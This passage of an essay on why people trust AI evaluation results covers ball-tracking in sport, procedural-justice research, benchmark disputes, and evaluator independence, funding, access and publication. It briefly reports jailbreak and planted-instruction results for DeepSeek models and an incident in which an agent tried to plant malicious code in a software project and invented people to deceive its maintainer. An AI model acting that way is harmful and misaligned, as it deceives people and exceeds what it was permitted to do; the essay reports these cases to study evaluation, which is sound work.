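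Cricket uses ball-tracking more cautiously. When a ball hits the batter's leg, the umpire must judge whether it would otherwise have hit the wicket, and a team can ask for a review. An opinion piece in The Roar describes a zone of about 55 mm around the edge of the stumps (the upright sticks of the wicket). If the ball's projected path falls in this zone, the umpire's original decision stands. Cardiff University's summary of *Bad call* (2016), a later book by Collins, Evans and Christopher Higgins, praises cricket for using the technology to support umpires instead of overruling them.

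The zone is much wider than the machine's stated error, which Hawkins had claimed was within 5 mm in most cases and 20 mm in hard ones. It therefore does more than allow for measurement error. It also keeps the umpire's authority in any case that a spectator would call close. As a result, two identical balls can produce opposite decisions if two umpires judged them differently, which a tennis player who values consistency might find intolerable.

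### Fully automated calls

Most top tournaments have since replaced line judges, so the machine makes every call and players have no human calls to challenge. On clay, where the ball leaves a visible mark, this has caused repeated arguments. At the Madrid Open in April 2026, the system gave Zheng Qinwen an ace, and her opponent Elena Rybakina pointed to a mark outside the line. The umpire replied that she could not leave her chair to inspect it. "I won't trust it at all," Rybakina said afterwards (Front Office Sports, *Tennis Star Calls Out ‘Wrong’ Electric Line-Calling System in Madrid*, 2026).

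The mark doesn't prove that she was right. Recently Heard's *Tennis Adopted Electronic Line Calling On Clay And Created A Ball-mark Monster* (2026) explains that a ball flattens when it lands, and that the shape of its mark depends on the weather, the angle of the shot and how much loose brick dust covers that part of the court. The men's tour had paid for a video about how marks can mislead and sent it to players before introducing electronic line calling on clay, but players still got angry.

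Alexander Zverev, who had photographed a mark in Madrid a year earlier, said he could understand an error of one or two millimetres but not four or five centimetres. His distinction is a good one, because if the standard deviation of the system's error is near 4.5 mm, ordinary measurement error will almost never reach 4 centimetres. Either the system had malfunctioned or the mark was misleading, and quoting the average error could not settle which.

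At the 2026 US Open, the organisers admitted that the electronic line-calling system had failed when it called out a shot by Anna Kalinskaya that replays showed was comfortably in. EssentiallySports' *US Open Admits Protocol Error After Electronic Line-Call Blunder* reports that a video review should have been available, but the umpire did not use one and refused Kalinskaya's request for a supervisor. At Wimbledon in 2025, an operator accidentally switched off the tracking during a match. According to Front Office Sports, the club then removed the operators' ability to do so. We can learn almost nothing from these failures about how precisely a working system measures a bounce, but they weaken the claim that nobody needs to be able to overrule it.

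Other players defend automated calls, often without claiming that they are accurate. Taylor Fritz likes not having to stop mid-point to look for a mark. "Whether it might miss a call or not, I don't care," he said, because at least it was consistent. Aryna Sabalenka prefers the machine because some umpires are reluctant to admit a mistake. The French Open kept its line judges for 2026 (RNZ, 2025), so players who want a person to examine the mark can still have that at one large tournament.

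### Research on fair procedures

Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1970s, beginning with mock trials. *Procedural Justice* (1975), by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, describes experiments in which students played rival companies in a business game until one side was accused of spying. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of trial and fixed the verdict in advance. In the adversarial version each side had its own lawyer, while in the inquisitorial version a single investigator presented both cases. Students were more satisfied with the adversarial trial and its verdict, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted control over how the judge heard their case.

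Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader list in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980). On his account, people judge a procedure by whether it:

- treats people consistently;
- keeps the decision-maker's bias out;
- uses accurate information;
- allows the correction of mistakes;
- represents the people it affects;
- meets ordinary ethical standards.

Leventhal based this list on reasoning rather than an experiment, but it fits the tennis players well. Fritz cares about consistency, Sabalenka about bias and Rybakina about correction. Accuracy is also on the list, so measured error and perceived fairness overlap. A machine that is often wrong will eventually seem unfair, even if its operators are polite.

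In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also value fair treatment as a sign that a group respects them. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) tested the idea by setting students work goals. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others only after it was final, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. An organisation could therefore seem fairer by consulting people whose views it intends to ignore, which should worry anyone who wants trust to depend on trustworthiness.

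*Justice at the Millennium* (2001), by Jason Colquitt and colleagues, pooled 183 studies, largely of employees. People's satisfaction with an outcome correlated more strongly with the perceived fairness of the outcome itself (0.61) than with the perceived fairness of the procedure (0.48). For trust in whoever made the decision, procedure had the slightly stronger correlation, at 0.61 compared with 0.57 for the outcome. These correlations don't show that fair procedures produce trust, because an employee who already trusts her manager may see every procedure as fair.

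Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples and found that fair procedures made the most difference when people got a bad outcome. Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind (1998) found that being allowed to speak strongly affected people's reactions when they did not know whether the person in charge was trustworthy, and much less when they knew that the person was or was not. Many readers of AI results do not know whether the evaluators are trustworthy, because they have only a vague idea of who tested the model.

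Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, found a limit to the effect of fair procedures. She and Elizabeth Mullen (2002) surveyed Americans about Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami fought to keep him from returning to his father. They questioned the same people before federal agents seized the boy, shortly afterwards, and after his return to Cuba. People with strong moral convictions about the case judged the result and the fairness of the process largely by whether he ended up where they thought he belonged, and their earlier views of how fair the authorities were made little difference. Jaime Napier and Tyler (2008) reanalysed some of Skitka's data and argued that procedure still mattered to people with strong convictions, so the safer conclusion is that conviction weakens the effect without removing it.

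Nearly all this research concerns decisions about people, such as verdicts, pay and custody. Someone reading that a model completed a simulated network attack has not won or lost anything as directly, and is being asked to believe a fact. A fair procedure can still help her decide whether to believe it, because she usually cannot see the measurement error and may treat an even-handed test as a sign that the error is small. But this inference is not always sound, because a fair test can use a faulty answer key. A company with a strong incentive to cheat may also still report the right number.

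### Experiments with algorithms

Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu tested how a favourable result affects people's views of an algorithm's fairness in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read about an algorithm that decides which workers earn a "Master" qualification, which gives access to more jobs. The researchers varied whether the participant received the qualification, whether the algorithm was biased against particular groups, and how its makers had developed it. Participants rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of describing the algorithm as very biased.

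A worker may have a reason other than selfishness to think less of an algorithm that rejects her. If she thinks she is good at her job, she has some reason to treat the rejection as evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. By Bayes' rule, she would then lower her opinion of it even if she cared only about accuracy. Sceptics of AI results may reason the same way. Someone confident that language models cannot hack will regard a high hacking score as evidence against the test.

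The literature as a whole does not show whether outcome, accuracy or procedure matters most to perceived fairness. Christopher Starke and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2022) and found that judgements depended heavily on the context and on the person judging. The studies used such different scenarios and measures that a single ranking of the three factors would mean little.

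Some experiments have asked people to weigh accuracy against a feature of the procedure. In *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in AI* (2022), Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants on whether AI systems should be able to explain their decisions. People wanted explanations whether the system was more or less accurate. But when they had to trade one for the other, they prioritized accuracy, especially when the stakes were high.

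*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect statistical model when they had a small say in its forecasts, even though the model's error was the same. Participants forecast students' test scores and earned more for better forecasts. In one study, just under half chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About seven in ten chose it when they could adjust each forecast slightly, and it hardly mattered whether the limit was 2 points or 10.

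The two experiments are compatible. Nussberger and colleagues told people how accurate each system was, and people accepted the figure. When an AI evaluation is contested, its accuracy is in doubt, and readers have to judge it from the procedure and whatever else they know. So a developer who answers a complaint about procedure by repeating a small margin of error is relying on a figure its critics no longer believe.

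### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI was holding back. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

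There is good evidence that the process was uneven. It was clearly unfair to the mathematicians, some of whom might have declined to help OpenAI if they had known. Rival developers also had a grievance, since OpenAI could study problems that they could not. Even without training on the answers, a company can use such access to decide which version of a model to develop further. Readers had also assumed that the benchmark was independent of the company announcing the score.

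The evidence that OpenAI's score was wrong is much weaker. The public version of o3 scored only about 10 per cent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. But this was not the model OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. Any of these differences could lower the score without anyone having cheated.

Epoch AI reported a more direct check in January 2026, on the hardest tier of problems. OpenAI had access to 28 of these problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18 per cent) and 10 of the 20 (50 per cent). A model that had memorised the available answers should have done better on the 28. The held-back problems may have been easier, and a 2026 result can't settle whether o3 benefited from OpenAI's access in 2024, but this is the right kind of evidence.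 Epoch AI now also discloses what OpenAI owns and can see, and doing so from the start would have prevented much of the original anger. Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in June 2026, but that was a separate issue.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models using millions of votes from visitors, who type a question, read two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many unreleased models on the site and publish only the scores they liked. They reported that Meta had tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with those companies.

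Smaller developers were at a disadvantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights shared about 30 per cent. A developer with more data can tune its models to what voters like. The site's operators replied that they had announced their policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any developer could use it. But such a policy can still favour companies with enough staff to prepare 27 models.

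Whether this made the scores wrong depends on how much the 27 models differed in quality. If they were equally good and each rating had a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead over another model corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of votes against it, which is a small advantage but enough to change places near the top of the table. If the developer released that model, new votes would gradually remove the excess. If the 27 really differed in quality, the best would mostly have earned its place, and choosing it would be ordinary product development. The operators made roughly this argument, and it is a good answer to the charge of inflated scores, but it doesn't address the disadvantage to developers with fewer attempts.

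Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 gave critics a better example. Meta advertised second place on the leaderboard, but that rank belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. The public version ranked around 32nd when the site tested it. As far as anyone has shown, both ratings were accurate for the model that voters saw. The mistake was letting people take the experimental model's score for the public model's. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. They also released the votes for inspection and tightened their policy. The policy change addressed a flaw in the procedure that recounting the votes would not have fixed.

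### The US government's test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. CAISI found that the American models did better on nearly every benchmark. With a common jailbreaking technique (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their task.

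DeepSeek has an obvious complaint about the process. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the Commerce Secretary responded to the report by saying that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also counted how often each model repeated what it called Chinese Communist Party narratives, but didn't do the same for official American positions. Foreign buyers could reasonably suspect that CAISI would have been slower to publish the opposite result.

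The 94 per cent figure could still be right even if the process behind it looks suspicious, and an earlier outside test had a similar result. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated attack to try 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, and all 50 succeeded. Cisco is an American company that sells security products, so it isn't disinterested either. But DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so anyone who doubts the finding can repeat the attack.

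In the same Cisco test, 96 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1, a large American model with public weights, and 26 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's o1-preview, so weak safeguards were not unique to Chinese companies. Public weights do not fully explain weak safeguards either, since one of the four American models in CAISI's evaluation was gpt-oss, which anyone can download. A buyer can treat that evaluation as good evidence that DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse in 2025, but as much weaker evidence that this was because they were Chinese.

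## What independent evaluators add and what weakens them

CAISI's figure for DeepSeek was easier to believe because Cisco had already reported something similar. How much a second report should add depends on how likely its source was to agree even if the claim was false. The suspicious listener in the earlier example was 20 per cent sure that a new model could break into company networks, and only 27 per cent sure after the developer said so. Suppose an outside evaluator tests the model and agrees with the developer. If the listener expects this evaluator to confirm 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, he multiplies his odds by 9 and becomes 77 per cent sure. If he expects it to confirm the same share of true claims but 60 per cent of false ones, he multiplies his odds by only 1.5 and becomes 36 per cent sure.

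The developer is expected to produce 18 true reports and 48 false ones. Both evaluators confirm the same 16 or so true reports, but the strict evaluator confirms about 5 of the false ones and the compliant evaluator confirms 29.

An honest evaluator can also miss false claims. If it reuses the developer's questions and the answer key is wrong, it will repeat the developer's mistake. If it confirmed 90 per cent of false claims for this reason, its agreement would leave the listener 27 per cent confident that the claim was true. An evaluator with its own questions and harness is worth more than one that reruns the company's test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, keeps one set of tasks private and compares each model's score on that set with its score on the others.

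Disagreement can count for even more. If the strict evaluator declines to confirm the claim, the listener's confidence in it should drop from 27 per cent to 4. If the compliant one declines, it should still drop to 9, because an evaluator that usually goes along with the company has little reason to contradict it. METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader who suspects METR of being too friendly to AI companies should give more weight to its doubt about the threshold than to its agreement about the risk.

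### The AEF-1 standard

Outsiders cannot observe how often an evaluator would confirm a false claim, so they have to judge the evaluator by its circumstances. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard for these circumstances, AEF-1, first issued in 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, and the European Union's AI Office has endorsed the standard's main provisions.

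*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum conditions AEF-1 sets for calling an evaluation independent. The evaluator should at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally examine its internal workings. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to be thorough. It should also control what it tests, how it tests and how it presents the results.

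The standard also asks for disclosure. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says that under the standard it reports which model versions it tested, when it had access, which tools and settings it used, who paid, and what other conflicts of interest it had. If it removes sensitive material, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

Disclosing a weakness, such as too little time for testing, doesn't correct it, but it lets readers allow for it. Adan and colleagues also object that the organisations drafting such standards already had the resources to meet them. They describe an international test of AI agents in 2025 in which Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and helped to analyse the results. There is no record that Kenya ran the models itself, and a country can be credited as an author of a test without being able to repeat it.

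### Who pays

The best evidence on how payment affects evaluators comes from pollution inspections. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates. The researchers arranged their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did.

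The researchers then assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team check some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of the payment, but it does show that legally required audits can produce mostly worthless reports when the company being audited picks and pays the auditor.

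Anthropic's first arrangement for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, resembles the old system in Gujarat in this respect. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

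In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Tom's Guide reports that AI evaluators make a similar demand in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Accenture may still do honest work, but an unfavourable report could cost it far more than the evaluation fee, so its support for Anthropic's findings is weaker evidence than support from an evaluator with no other business at stake.

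METR comes closer to that description. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. NPR quotes METR's admission that this arrangement "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." SecureBio takes money from some for-profit companies to cover its costs, but the payment never depends on the results. That removes the most obvious incentive to favor a company, though an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be agreeable.

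Pooling the money would reduce this dependence on any one company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would help start. A single company could no longer punish an evaluator by withholding the evaluator's fee. But if the company could still choose its evaluator, evaluators would have to please it. In Gujarat, the researchers took over both the payment and the choice.

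### Access and time

SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure, which NPR describes. SecureBio's time with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, was also short, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do.

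Limited testing time weakens a reassuring result much more than an alarming one. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that shows only with the right prompts and tools, and an evaluator has a 10 per cent chance each day of finding them. A reader who thinks it 50 per cent likely that the ability exists should still think it 40 per cent likely after the evaluator has searched for four days and found nothing. After 20 days, that estimate should fall to 11 per cent. But if the evaluator finds the ability on the second day, that finding is as strong as one made on the nineteenth. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 beat all its human experts' scores on tests of biological knowledge, and the short testing period is no reason to doubt that result. SecureBio called the results on longer practical tasks strong but less conclusive.

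Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because AI companies "have all the bargaining power". A company can also refuse access. Anthropic declined to let the UK's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to a Financial Times story cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI had tested several earlier Anthropic models, including the first Mythos, and its findings led Anthropic to change its safeguards.

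The refusal looks suspicious because it came weeks after AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by models in its hacking tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic acknowledged the episode and paused some outside hacking tests, so it may have refused for safety reasons, but it may also have wanted to avoid another embarrassing report. As Ticong points out, Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It still let AISI test that model, so the restriction on Mythos 5.1 does not explain the refusal. Whatever the motive, other evaluators could reasonably conclude that a company may deny them access after an unwelcome finding.

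Embedding is supposed to give evaluators more access and more time. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved in, with desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that they cannot see customer data, exchanges with lawyers or, usually, the design of the models. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

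Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot decide to do without its examiners.

### Freedom to publish

An evaluator with excellent access may still be unable to tell the public what it found. In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would decide their own conclusions and what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports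 from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

Control over publication does most harm when a company can try several evaluators and publish only the report it likes best. Suppose it hires three, each with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly confirming a false claim. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one confirms a false claim. If the company publishes only a confirming report, the suspicious listener who knows how it was chosen should raise their confidence in the claim from 27 per cent to 58 per cent, rather than to the 77 per cent that would be justified if the company had hired only one evaluator. A register of evaluations, announced before anyone knows the results, would let readers notice missing reports.

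The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows subtler pressures. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, conducted it at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

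They also admitted that, while drafting and editing, they had worried that the report might deter other developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. This disclosure is unusually frank, and it should make readers more cautious about the report's tone than about its facts. Tom's Guide treated the investigation as an independent account of what had happened, while Reuters described the edits and redactions in a story about the companies' power over evaluators. Anthropic was not deterred, and later brought METR in to investigate incidents of its own.

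METR's terms for its six embedded staff are better. Anthropic has no veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

Even permitted redactions can remove most of the evidence. In a separate project, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR noted at the top of the report. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions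 made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up as well.

Readers of that report must trust METR where they would once have had to trust Anthropic. This is still an improvement, because METR gains little from the answer, while Anthropic had several reasons to care about it. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because the company was publicly calling for slower AI development. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the company was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving faster.

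### Personal ties

Evaluators and developers often know one another. METR disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. NPR reports that METR's conflict-of-interest policy is meant to balance "required skills and potential bias".

Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably met during their careers. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too familiar with a company. Rotation has a drawback in a field this small, because each new evaluator has to learn how the company works and knows far less about its systems than the company does.

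Friendly contacts with staff can also help an evaluator, since employees know where the problems are. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It is unclear who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from interviews at OpenAI, even if their contracts let them interview anyone they choose. In a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators call for protection from retaliation.

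### Whether audits and labels make people believe a result

Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller system of auditing in their January 2026 paper. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, and assign each audit one of four assurance levels. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company gives them, while those at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the best of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. They also call for standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors themselves. Audit findings would expire when the system they describe changed.

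Readers could learn from the assurance levels how hard it would have been for the company to fool the auditor, which is much of what they need to know to apply Bayes' rule, but they might not use it. The argument for AI audits relies on the experience of other industries, where the clearest evidence concerns lenders. Michael Minnis, in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (2011), found that privately held American companies with audited accounts paid less interest on their loans. Lenders also gave audited figures more weight in setting the rate, with good reason, because the audited accounts better predicted the companies' later cash flows.

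Part of the benefit of an audit may come from choosing to have one. Britain stopped requiring audits of many private companies in 2004. *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, by Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2011), compares the companies that kept their audits with those that dropped them. Companies that kept the audit received better credit ratings than before, even though the audits were no more thorough, while companies that dropped it received worse ratings. Keeping the audit showed that a company was willing to be inspected, which it could not show when audits were mandatory.

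Both studies are about professionals who lose money when they believe bad figures. Members of the public get a much briefer message, often just a label. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the survey, a label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased people's trust and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the system worked, which are closer to the worries a safety result addresses.

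Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues got a different result in a preregistered experiment, *In Seal We Trust?* (2024). Seals generally had no effect on people's trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The two studies used different labels and scenarios, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Still, it makes sense that a seal's effect would depend on trust in its issuer, since people have little reason to believe an organisation they have never heard of. "Independently evaluated" may therefore mean little to people who know nothing about METR or SecureBio.

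Even a label that works can mislead. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. AI companies would face the same temptation under a lenient certification scheme. The White House accord of September 2026 asks them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator but does not say how the reviews should be done.

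### Whom people would trust to test AI

In polls, people generally prefer independent experts to governments, and governments to companies. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 72 per cent of US adults said independent experts should test and evaluate AI systems, more than chose either the government or the companies. The order was the same in Anthropic's own large survey. Verasight's respondents preferred the government to Anthropic, though most chose neither.

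Public trust in universities is especially high. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, surveyed people in 17 countries. Between 76 and 82 per cent had confidence in their national universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest. Governments and commercial organisations ranked lowest. Three in four respondents also said that safeguards such as independent checks and certification would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Given the seal experiment, that figure probably overstates the effect of a real label.

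The British results vary by age. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 adults on who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely. An independent regulator was the most popular choice, with 41 per cent, but people aged 18 to 24 most often chose the companies that develop AI. Some of them may have meant that the companies should take the blame when something goes wrong, and they could still want someone else to do the testing.

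"Independent experts" is also an easy answer to choose because it refers to no one in particular. A real evaluator has donors, friends at the companies and perhaps a commercial sponsor, and people who hear about these ties may trust it less than they trust independent experts in the abstract. The surveys give a developer good reason to let an outside body present an important result, but the developer cannot expect 72 per cent of the audience to believe whichever body it picks.

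### Expertise, legal mandates and public money

The need for expertise justifies evaluators' past employment and friendships in the industry, but not payment or other business between the evaluator's organisation and the developer. Defenders of today's arrangements argue that only people close to the industry understand the models well enough to test them. This argument is strong for individuals, because an evaluator who has never seen how a developer trains a model may miss tricks that a former employee would look for. But METR has much of the relevant expertise and takes no fees, and Accenture could have had embedded evaluators somewhere without also selling Anthropic's products.

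Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. NPR reports that no such law exists, and that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them. A mandate would stop companies from dictating four-day tests or excluding an evaluator after a bad report. It would also subject the least cooperative developers to inspection, who matter most and will never volunteer. If Lennox and Pittman's finding carries over, companies could no longer earn credit by volunteering for inspection, but the benefits of a mandate seem to outweigh that loss.

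The stronger objection to a mandate is that it could produce many useless audits. Gujarat required factory audits for years, and the auditors still hid most of the pollution. Any AI law would therefore need to specify who chooses the evaluator and who pays, and someone would have to recheck a sample of the work. Taxpayers need not fund this. The US agency that examines national banks gets most of its money from fees those banks must pay, so a bank cannot withhold funding from an examiner it dislikes.

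Public funding also achieves little without a legal right to test models. AISI is a well-regarded public institute with years of experience, but it could not test Mythos 5.1 before release because Anthropic refused. Government evaluators have political interests too, as the dispute over CAISI's report on DeepSeek showed, and a minister can put pressure on an institute whose budget he controls. A country could reduce this risk by having an independent body assign the work to several evaluators, including academics, and by publishing their reports even when they disagree. People who distrust the government could then compare its findings with those of at least one other source.

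## How wording and format affect belief

The wording of an AI evaluation result can change what readers believe. Scientists and officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent, and a developer may have the same fear about telling readers what its test missed. To check whether the fear is justified, we need to distinguish between trust in a number, trust in the people who produced it, and willingness to act on it, because wording can change one without changing the others.

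### Ranges and vague caveats

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) reported four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of jobless people in Britain at an estimated 1,484,000. One group read only that. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw no range, but read that there was some uncertainty around the estimate and that "it could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7. The averages across the three topics were:

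| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a vague caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. The differences between the range and the estimate alone were small enough to be due to chance.

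Pooling the four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that the range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the caveat lowered it by 0.55. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the range would rank at about the 44th percentile for trust in the number among those who saw the estimate alone, and the average reader of the caveat at about the 29th. The range lowered trust in the source by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations, and the caveat by 0.21.

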